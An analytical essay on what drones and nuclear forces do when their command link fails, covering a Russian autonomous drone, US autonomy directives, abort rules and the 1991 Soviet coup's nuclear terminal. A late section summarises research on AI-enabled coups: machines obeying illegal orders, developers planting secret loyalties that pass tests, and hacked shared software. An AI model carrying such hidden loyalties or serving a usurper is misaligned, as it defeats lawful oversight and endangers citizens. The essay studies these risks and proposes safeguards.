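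The wreckage is better evidence about the drone's link than about how it chose its target. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so drones in the group was transmitting. The missing antennas are stronger evidence than the radio silence, because a drone can receive radio commands without transmitting but not without an antenna. An explosion can destroy an antenna, but Ukraine had found similar wreckage without one before the attack, and some of the AI-equipped drones came down largely intact.

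The drone probably never had a link to lose. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that it had no connection to its "original operator", which could give the impression that it had broken away from someone's control. Its parts suggest that the Russians built it to fly alone from launch. It needed no timeout or lost-link default, and nobody could have recalled it.

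The evidence that the Molniya chose its own target is weaker. DroneXL points out that a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need an antenna either. Such a drone could still have used the small Nvidia computer that investigators found to navigate, although DroneXL argues that it would have had no use for one. DroneXL reports that another Russian drone, the V2U, used the same kind of computer to navigate by comparing camera images with stored terrain, and the Molniya carried terrain images too. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the computer costs a few hundred dollars and is available through resale markets, so its presence does not point to a secret weapons programme.

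The best evidence is the drone's code. The computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said the code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognize and attack. If they are right, the drone could select a target. The code does not show what the software selected in the last seconds before the crash. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but their article does not show that of the drone that killed the three people.

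It also matters how much of the target selection the operators left to the software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone to a specific place. Picking out a propane tank at a station the operators had already chosen is similar to finding the weak spot on a chosen bomber. Attacking any propane tank along the route would leave much more of the selection to the software. The published evidence does not show how widely the Molniya would have searched.

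Ukraine is running similar tests. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were trying out systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though there were no reports of deaths from them by late August. These tests are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's stated position that a human must make any decision to strike. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. The tests justify her concern, although the large-scale use of machine vision has so far been to attack targets that an operator had already chosen.

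### Keeping the link with a cable

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable largely avoids losing its link. As it flies, it unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so radio jamming cannot block them. Russian forces began using such drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The pilot can watch the target until impact or turn the drone away at the last moment.

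The spool of optical fibre adds weight and limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometres at most. The fibre can also snag on a tree or break. The drone therefore still needs a default for when it loses its link, although an enemy cannot cause that loss by jamming.

Longer flights need a different solution. Farrell (2026) reports in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* that the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone, takes commands by satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia has put mesh networks on long-range drones that attack Kyiv. Each drone in such a network can relay signals for the others, so defenders may have to block several paths at once. Both methods make the link harder to cut but still depend on radio.

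### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let a weapon that lost its link finish an attack but not pick a new target. This clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued that January, omits the clause but keeps much of its effect in the definitions. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that should engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone designed to hunt for any tank after losing contact would therefore be an autonomous weapon, even if a pilot normally chose its targets.

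Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops use them. The exceptions include some weapons that defend bases and vehicles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Neither the 2012 directive nor the 2023 one banned autonomous weapons, and both required senior approval for most of them. But the 2012 directive explicitly required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons so that a lost link would not lead them to new targets. The 2023 definition depends on what the designers intend, and a drone may switch to the wrong target without anyone intending it. More general rules cover that case. They list jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, and they require designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels",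 which need not be zero.

The 2023 directive also requires both kinds of weapon to complete an attack within a time and area that match their commanders' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further instructions from an operator, so if the link is down, it can only stop. A weapon that is still within its limits may continue even if it has lost contact. This version was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI published terms of an agreement with the Pentagon that cited it by date.

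### Calling off an attack

A loitering munition circles over an area until it has a target to dive on. The American Switchblade and the Israeli Harop let their operators break off an attack late in the dive, for instance if a child comes into view, but only while the link works. To protect bystanders after the link drops, designers can make the munition abort the attack automatically and, if it cannot return or land safely, destroy itself away from people. The Hague rule on drifting mines similarly requires them to become harmless once their owner has lost control of them.

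The argument for completing the attack is that a person has already looked at the target and decided to attack it. If the weapon aborts, the enemy can cancel that decision by jamming the link. The argument against is that the person decided based on what he could see at the time, and nobody can stop the weapon if the scene changes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that jamming cuts the link in 60 attacks after the pilots have locked on to their targets. In 2% of cases, something changes after the lock that would have made the pilot call off the attack. If the drones carry on by default, about one of the 60 attacks goes ahead wrongly. If they abort by default, none does, but about 59 attacks that the pilots still want will fail. Aborting is the less harmful rule only if a wrong attack is more than 49 times (98% ÷ 2%) as bad as a missed one. That probably isn't so for a tank in an empty field,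 but it easily could be in a town, where a wrong attack could kill a family.

The 2% risk also depends on how long the drone flies alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres, the longest lock-on range that CSIS reports, in 72 seconds. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each second that a civilian walks into the blast area, the risk is about 2% over 500 metres and 7% over two kilometres. At 7%, aborting becomes the better rule once a wrong attack is only about 13 times as bad as a missed one. Locking on from further away helps the drone get past a jammer, but it also leaves more time between the pilot's decision and the hit.

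Losing the chance to abort matters less if the pilot could not have used it anyway. When video arrives two or three seconds late, he may not see a child in time to abort, even over a working link.

Designers could also combine the two rules. A drone might carry on if it lost contact within 20 seconds of impact and abort if it lost contact earlier, so that it never completed an attack after more than 20 seconds without contact. But an enemy who could jam the link more than 20 seconds before impact could again stop every attack.

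## Who gains and loses power under each default

An enemy who can stop every attack with a jammer partly controls the force. The table shows who in effect decides what a force does under four defaults when four things go wrong. Forces that hold or return belong in the first column, since they also stop attacking while out of contact.

| Event | Stand down | Carry on | Hand over | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
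| Harmless outage | Nobody: the force stops, whatever the controller wants | The controller, through the last order | The subordinate | Whoever set the trigger, unless it needs other signs as well |
| Enemy jamming | The enemy, who can stop the force at will | The controller, through the last order; the enemy can only block new ones | The subordinate, at a moment the enemy chooses | The enemy, who can provoke a strike, unless the trigger needs other signs |
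| The controller's death | The killer, if there is one, until a successor can send valid orders | The dead controller, through the last order | The subordinate | The dead controller, through a trigger set in advance |
| A rival seizes the link and codes | The rival | The rival | The rival, unless subordinates refuse | The rival |

The bottom row is almost the same in every column because a rival with both the link and the codes never triggers the default. A rival with the link but not the codes can only block signals, so he is in the same position as an enemy with a jammer.

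### Renewal as a veto

If a force needs its orders renewed regularly, its controller can stop it by doing nothing. Under positive control, American leaders had this power over their bombers until they sent the "go" order.

Renewal also makes the controller indispensable. If a general who wants to use the force for his own ends kills the controller before getting the codes, the force stands down. He therefore has a reason to keep the controller alive, though perhaps as a prisoner he can threaten until he gets the codes. A foreign enemy who only wants the force to stop has a reason to kill the controller.

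A domestic rival may also want the force to stop. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that coups have succeeded with very few soldiers when nobody else intervened. About 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Such plotters would benefit if the army stood down whenever it lost contact with the president, since they would only need to cut his communications. A fail-safe default therefore prevents a usurper without the codes from using the army, at the risk of leaving the president undefended.

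### Orders that outlast the person who gave them

Under a carry-on default, an unmanned system that loses contact keeps following its controller's last order. In Ukraine, this prevents Russian jammers from cancelling an attack by cutting the link, but the commander cannot cancel it either, which matters most on the long flights to refineries.

A leader who can call off an attack can offer to do so in return for a concession. Once he loses control of his force, he can no longer make that offer, and the enemy has less reason to talk to him. Some leaders might want this, because nobody can then talk them into withdrawing the threat.

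A fail-deadly default could let a leader bind his successor. Suppose a president who expects to lose office the next day sends drones on a long mission and then has the transmitter destroyed. The new president would have the authority to cancel the mission but no way to do it. The drones would carry on, as they would if their signal were jammed.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver, who named the always/never problem, distinguishes two ways of running a nuclear force. Under assertive control, leaders keep the weapons locked so that nobody can use them without codes or orders from the top. Under delegative control, subordinates can use the weapons themselves. Passing control to an officer when contact fails requires some delegation, because he cannot take charge of a weapon he cannot unlock.

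One arsenal can contain both defaults. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, told American senators in September 1991 that every Soviet long-range weapon had an electronic lock that needed codes from the leadership. He added that the country's 15,000 smaller battlefield weapons had fewer locks and were easier to carry away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991).

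Outsiders often do not know which kind of control a country uses. Narang (2020) writes that in most cases scholars infer it from the country's broader nuclear strategy. He also objects to sorting countries into two categories. In an interview summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argued that every nuclear state at some point hands the ability to use its weapons to someone lower in the chain of command, whether or not it also hands over the authority. On this view, countries differ mainly in when they hand over the ability. An assertive state does so late in a crisis, if at all, while a delegative state has already done so in peacetime.

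The timing matters because a state has to give commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons before it knows whether it will need to. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a greater risk of nuclear use that neither government intended, even if neither crosses the other's red lines. A leader can withdraw permission with one message, but an officer who has learned a code can still use it until someone changes it.

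Subordinates who hold the codes gain power even while the link works. In 1993 Blair wrote that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed to order an all-out strategic attack. If he was right, the generals had the codes to launch on their own, though the law forbade it. A president in that position depends on his generals' loyalty every day and has some reason not to antagonize them.

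If the officer who takes over when the link fails also maintains the link, he can make himself the controller by causing a fault. A government can guard against this by having one organization maintain the link and another take control when it fails, but the two organizations may conspire.

### Raising the price of killing a leader

A strike default makes it more dangerous to kill the controller, as long as the people who might do it know about the default. North Korea warns foreign enemies of the danger through its law on automatic retaliation, whereas the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret.

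Whether a strike default also deters rivals at home depends on its trigger. Perimeter required nuclear explosions as well as silence, so a general who quietly arrested the Soviet leader would not have met its conditions. If silence alone were enough, such an arrest would be extremely dangerous for everyone, including the plotters. A careful plotter would therefore try to seize the link and keep the signal going, and a strike default gives no protection against that. A plotter who was careless or had never heard of the trigger might cut the link and start a nuclear war by accident.

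### Gorbachev's terminal in August 1991

Hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, just before he was due to sign a treaty giving the country's republics more autonomy. He was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. The plotters formed an Emergency Committee and declared the vice president, Gennady Yanayev, acting president.

Three officers in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev's house looked after the portable terminal with which he could authorize a nuclear strike. At 16:32 on 18 August they lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby government exchange, and the exchange stopped answering soon after five. The fullest account comes from Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters and published the officers' testimony. Tsypkin (2004) translated the relevant passages in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*.

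The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, asked what was happening. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told him that this was how things should be, that it would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew all about it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's communications and guarded his house, so it could cut him off without a fight.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff unit that enabled the president to command the nuclear forces. He learned of the failure after 17:00, and the next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio, and he testified that he understood the rock slide was a cover story. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal back to Moscow. The officers left the house with it by 14:00 on 19 August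 and flew out that evening, after somebody had erased its memory.

Two other people had terminals. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, belonged to the Emergency Committee. General Mikhail Moiseyev was chief of the General Staff, and his allegiance is less clear. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) did too at first, but the newspaper then printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Gorbachev made Moiseyev defence minister immediately after the coup and said that Moiseyev had not supported it.

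### Whether the plotters could have launched

The witnesses disagreed about how much the loss of Gorbachev's terminal mattered. Boldyrev testified that without it "the whole system of [strategic nuclear forces] command and control is disabled." Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission in charge of the Soviet arms industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president's authorization.

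Both statements could be true, because the Soviet Union had different rules for starting a nuclear war and for answering an attack. Pavlov told the senators that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorize the use of nuclear weapons, except in retaliation. Under that rule, neither a Soviet leader nor a defence minister who had detained him could start a nuclear war alone. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a related safeguard. The system would not release a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning network, so to strike first, the leader and the defence minister would both have had to order the signal generated by hand.

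The Moscow Times' *WHOSE NUCLEAR BUTTON?* reports that Boldyrev asked someone to look into the fault and went home as usual, because the failure had no bearing on the country's ability to launch. This is hard to reconcile with his testimony, since an officer who thought the whole command system was down would surely have stayed at work. Perhaps he expected the line to come back within the hour, or perhaps he exaggerated the terminal's importance to the prosecutors. Stepankov concluded that the generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase was worth little.

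Accounts of the two remaining terminals also conflict. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated them once Gorbachev's had disappeared. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes, which made all three terminals useless and shut the politicians out. The foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said that the structure of military command "was not changed or modified in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). Moiseyev had good reason to claim credit for thwarting the plotters, and Bessmertnykh was trying to calm foreign governments. But Tsypkin and Moiseyev agree that the plotters' terminals stopped working, and Bessmertnykh's statement doesn't rule this out, because officers could have switched off terminals without altering the command structure.

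Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported that the plotters had held the release codes for 76 hours. Its source was a newspaper's account of a remark by a member of the delegation that brought Gorbachev home. The prosecutors' account is more reliable because they had questioned the officers who carried the terminal. It shows that the General Staff, not the Emergency Committee as a body, took a terminal that no longer worked.

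On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he was confident that nuclear weapons had stayed under control during the coup. Gorbachev answered "Absolutely", according to the National Security Archive's *Conversation with the U.S. Senator S. Nunn* (1991). Somebody in Moscow may have had control throughout, but Gorbachev himself had none. He was also asking for American support in the same conversation. The National Security Archive (2021) writes that Nunn was not reassured. Nunn went on to start the programme that helped remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

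Nunn also raised the idea of fitting missiles with a way to destroy themselves after an unauthorized launch. According to Pavlov, operational Soviet missiles already carried explosive charges for this purpose, while American ones did not. If so, whoever could set off the charges had the power to stop a missile even after launch.

### What the forces did

In August 1991, Gorbachev lost contact with the General Staff, but the missile crews and submarines stayed in contact with their headquarters, so no force's lost-link default was triggered.

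At six in the morning on 19 August, Yazov told the military leadership about the Emergency Committee and ordered the armed forces to a higher state of readiness, but nobody told the commanders what the alert was for. *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996) contains two generals' testimony about the order, given six months later. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had commanded the air force during the coup, said that practically everyone who received the order complied. Konstantin Kobets, who led the inquiry into the commanders' conduct, said that the order reached missile submarines in the Arctic and that crews loaded weapons onto aircraft.

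Yazov was the lawful defence minister and used the normal channels, so no authentication check would have exposed him. Officers did not lose their posts simply for obeying. Shaposhnikov said he removed officers who had done more than obey, for instance by organizing meetings in support of the coup or punishing soldiers who opposed it.

An order to launch might have met more resistance. Blair said that the heads of the navy, the air force and the Strategic Rocket Forces had agreed to disobey any such order from the plotters. Pavlov said that a launch required their approval. According to the Los Angeles Times, Blair still found it "unsettling" that the main obstacle to a launch was the personal opposition of a few commanders.

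Blair also said that American intelligence had overheard General Yuri Maksimov, the head of the rocket forces, ordering his mobile SS-25 missiles back from the field to their bases. This reduced their readiness when Yazov wanted it raised. Maksimov may have been one of the few who disobeyed. He could also have claimed to be obeying, because Yazov's order told commanders to guard their equipment more carefully, and missiles are easier to guard at their bases than in the field.

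### What each default would have done in 1991

If Soviet missiles had needed regular authorization from Gorbachev's terminal to stay ready for launch, they would have stood down soon after 16:32 on 18 August 1991 and stayed down for about 80 hours, until he got back to Moscow. The plotters could not have used them. But a few KGB technicians at a telephone exchange in Crimea would have disabled the country's missiles, and the General Staff would have been under great pressure to find a way round the rule.

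Under a carry-on default, the forces would have kept to their ordinary peacetime watch, the last order Gorbachev had approved. This would have been the best outcome of the four, but only because that order was harmless. If he had put the missiles on high alert the day before in a confrontation with the United States, they would have stayed on high alert while the only person entitled to end the alert was under arrest.

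An automatic handover would have rewarded the plotters. Tsypkin, citing Blair, writes that if Gorbachev died or left office, Soviet rules provided for activating a backup terminal for the vice president, Yanayev, who was the plotters' figurehead. There is no evidence that he received one. In Tsypkin's view, the officers who could have activated it were in no hurry to give it to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and might soon be in prison. They could not have delayed an automatic handover in this way.

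A system that launched on loss of contact alone would have started a nuclear war over an invented rock slide, but Perimeter would not have, because none of its other conditions was met.

Russia's presidents later tried to make it harder for a security service to cut off their communications. Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin returned several of its functions to the FSB, its main successor, but kept presidential bodyguards and communications in a separate service that answered directly to him. Tsypkin wrote in 2004 that cutting Putin's telephone lines would not be easy. This separation reduces the danger from the FSB, but the president still depends on the people who run the other service.

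### When nobody is there to refuse

The three service chiefs could refuse because the Soviet command system still ran through them. During the coup, Blair told the Los Angeles Times that in the early 1980s the Soviets had gone "fairly overboard with their infatuation with automation." Because the leadership could fire missiles without their crews, the country relied on the consciences of a few people at the top.

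Davidson and colleagues fear that automated armies could remove even that handful. In April 2025 they described future AI systems that would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and controlling weapons, and could run robots that replace soldiers. Today even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him, and soldiers sometimes refuse to help with a coup, whereas a machine would refuse only if somebody had designed or trained it to.

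The simplest danger is that the person in lawful command of the force can give it illegal orders. In one scenario, a country under threat hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then obey some of his illegal orders. He has the proper codes and a working link, so a lost-link default would never take effect.

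A developer could also redirect the force by building in a secret loyalty. The system would behave correctly in tests and in ordinary service, then take orders from someone outside the chain of command. Its heartbeat signal would still correctly show the lawful controller that the link was healthy, but not whose orders the force was following. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are the people most likely to do this, especially if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and few humans are left to notice.

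Hackers could disable some systems and take over others. If most of the army's machines share software, one flaw might let hackers reach many of them. Davidson and colleagues add that a plotter who cannot take command of the machines may still succeed by keeping them from intervening. Under a fail-safe default, he could do this by breaking their link to their controllers.

Their argument draws on past coups and on invented scenarios. The scenarios show how an AI-enabled coup could work but not how likely one is. The coups carried out by only a few dozen soldiers are also weak evidence about established democracies, where they acknowledge that coups of any size are rare. They reply that democracies are safe largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Their argument depends mainly on this claim. If it is true, replacing soldiers with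 machines that obey one person removes the main protection against coups. If the main protection is courts, elections and public opinion, the danger is smaller but still serious.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training the machines to refuse illegal orders, along with audits for secret loyalties and computer security that even senior executives cannot get around. Such training requires a way to tell which orders are illegal. Kobets faced the same problem with soldiers in 1992, when he told the Russian deputies that no army would ever storm a defended position if every soldier could judge for himself whether an order was criminal. He also said that no law had made the president supreme commander in peacetime. Soviet law in August 1991 therefore might not have settled whether a machine trained to follow it should obey Gorbachev or Yazov.

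### Two approvals out of three

A government can also make sure that no single person's approval is enough to move all of its unmanned forces. It can either divide the forces, so that each commander controls only some of them, or require several people to agree before any of the forces move.

Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the forces so that no single person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They also recommend that governments buy the systems from several suppliers, so that one hidden flaw or loyalty could not affect them all. But a very small share of an army has sometimes been enough for a coup, and dividing the forces increases the number of people who can start a fight on their own.

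The second problem is worse with nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up, the American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw a benefit in dividing control of its strategic arsenal among several republics, because this would "dilute the size of an attack" on the United States. Each republic could have fired fewer missiles than the whole Soviet Union, but any of several governments could then have made a mistake, and even a diluted attack could have destroyed American cities.

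The Soviet military chose divided approval after the coup. Shaposhnikov announced that written orders to move troops would need the signatures of both the commander in chief and the chief of the General Staff, as well as the approval of the president and parliament. The two signatures alone might not have helped in August 1991, when Yazov and Moiseyev held the equivalent posts. If Moiseyev was with the plotters, they already had both signatures. Requiring approval from the president and parliament made the rule much stronger because neither worked for the defence ministry.

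The same idea can apply to a force that stands down unless someone renews its orders. Suppose the president, the legislature and the supreme court each hold a key, and the force keeps operating for another 24 hours only if two of them approve. A usurper who captures the president and his key still needs approval from the legislature or the court. If both refuse, the force stands down when the time runs out.

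Any two of the three holders can also disarm the country by withholding approval. The legislature and the court could do this in a quarrel with an elected president. In a war, an enemy could disarm the country without fighting its forces by bribing or capturing two of the holders.

Requiring more approvals makes a force harder to usurp but easier to block. If the force needs *m* approvals out of *n*, a usurper has to obtain *m* of them, while any *n* − *m* + 1 holders can stop the force by refusing.

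| Approvals needed | Holders a usurper needs | Holders who can stop the force |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

The number of holders needed to seize the force and the number needed to switch it off always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of holders. With *n* fixed, making the force harder to seize therefore makes it easier to switch off. Adding holders can make both harder, as a three-of-five rule does, but five people also take longer to reach in an emergency.

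Requiring approval from two of three holders protects against a usurper better than relying on one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a usurper has a 10% chance of gaining control of each holder and that these chances are independent. His chance of getting at least two approvals is then 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single holder. But if two of the holders take orders from the same boss, as Yazov and his chief of staff did, gaining control of the boss yields both approvals and the chance returns to 10%.

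Dividing the approval also helps with ordinary faults. If each approval has a 5% chance of getting lost and the losses are independent, at least two of the three will arrive more than 99% of the time, whereas a single key would fail one time in 20. This works only if the approvals travel by separate routes all the way to the force. A jammer beside a drone blocks all three because they must reach the same antenna.

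Someone also has to decide which keys the force will accept. A usurper who can install new software could replace the list of key holders with his allies, so changes to the list need at least as many approvals as a renewal.

The time between renewals also affects who gains power. If renewals are daily and the president alone gives orders between them, a usurper who seizes his office just after a renewal has a working army for almost 24 hours, which could be long enough to arrest the legislature and the judges. Hourly renewals would leave him much less time, but any enemy who could jam the signals for an hour could then disarm the country.
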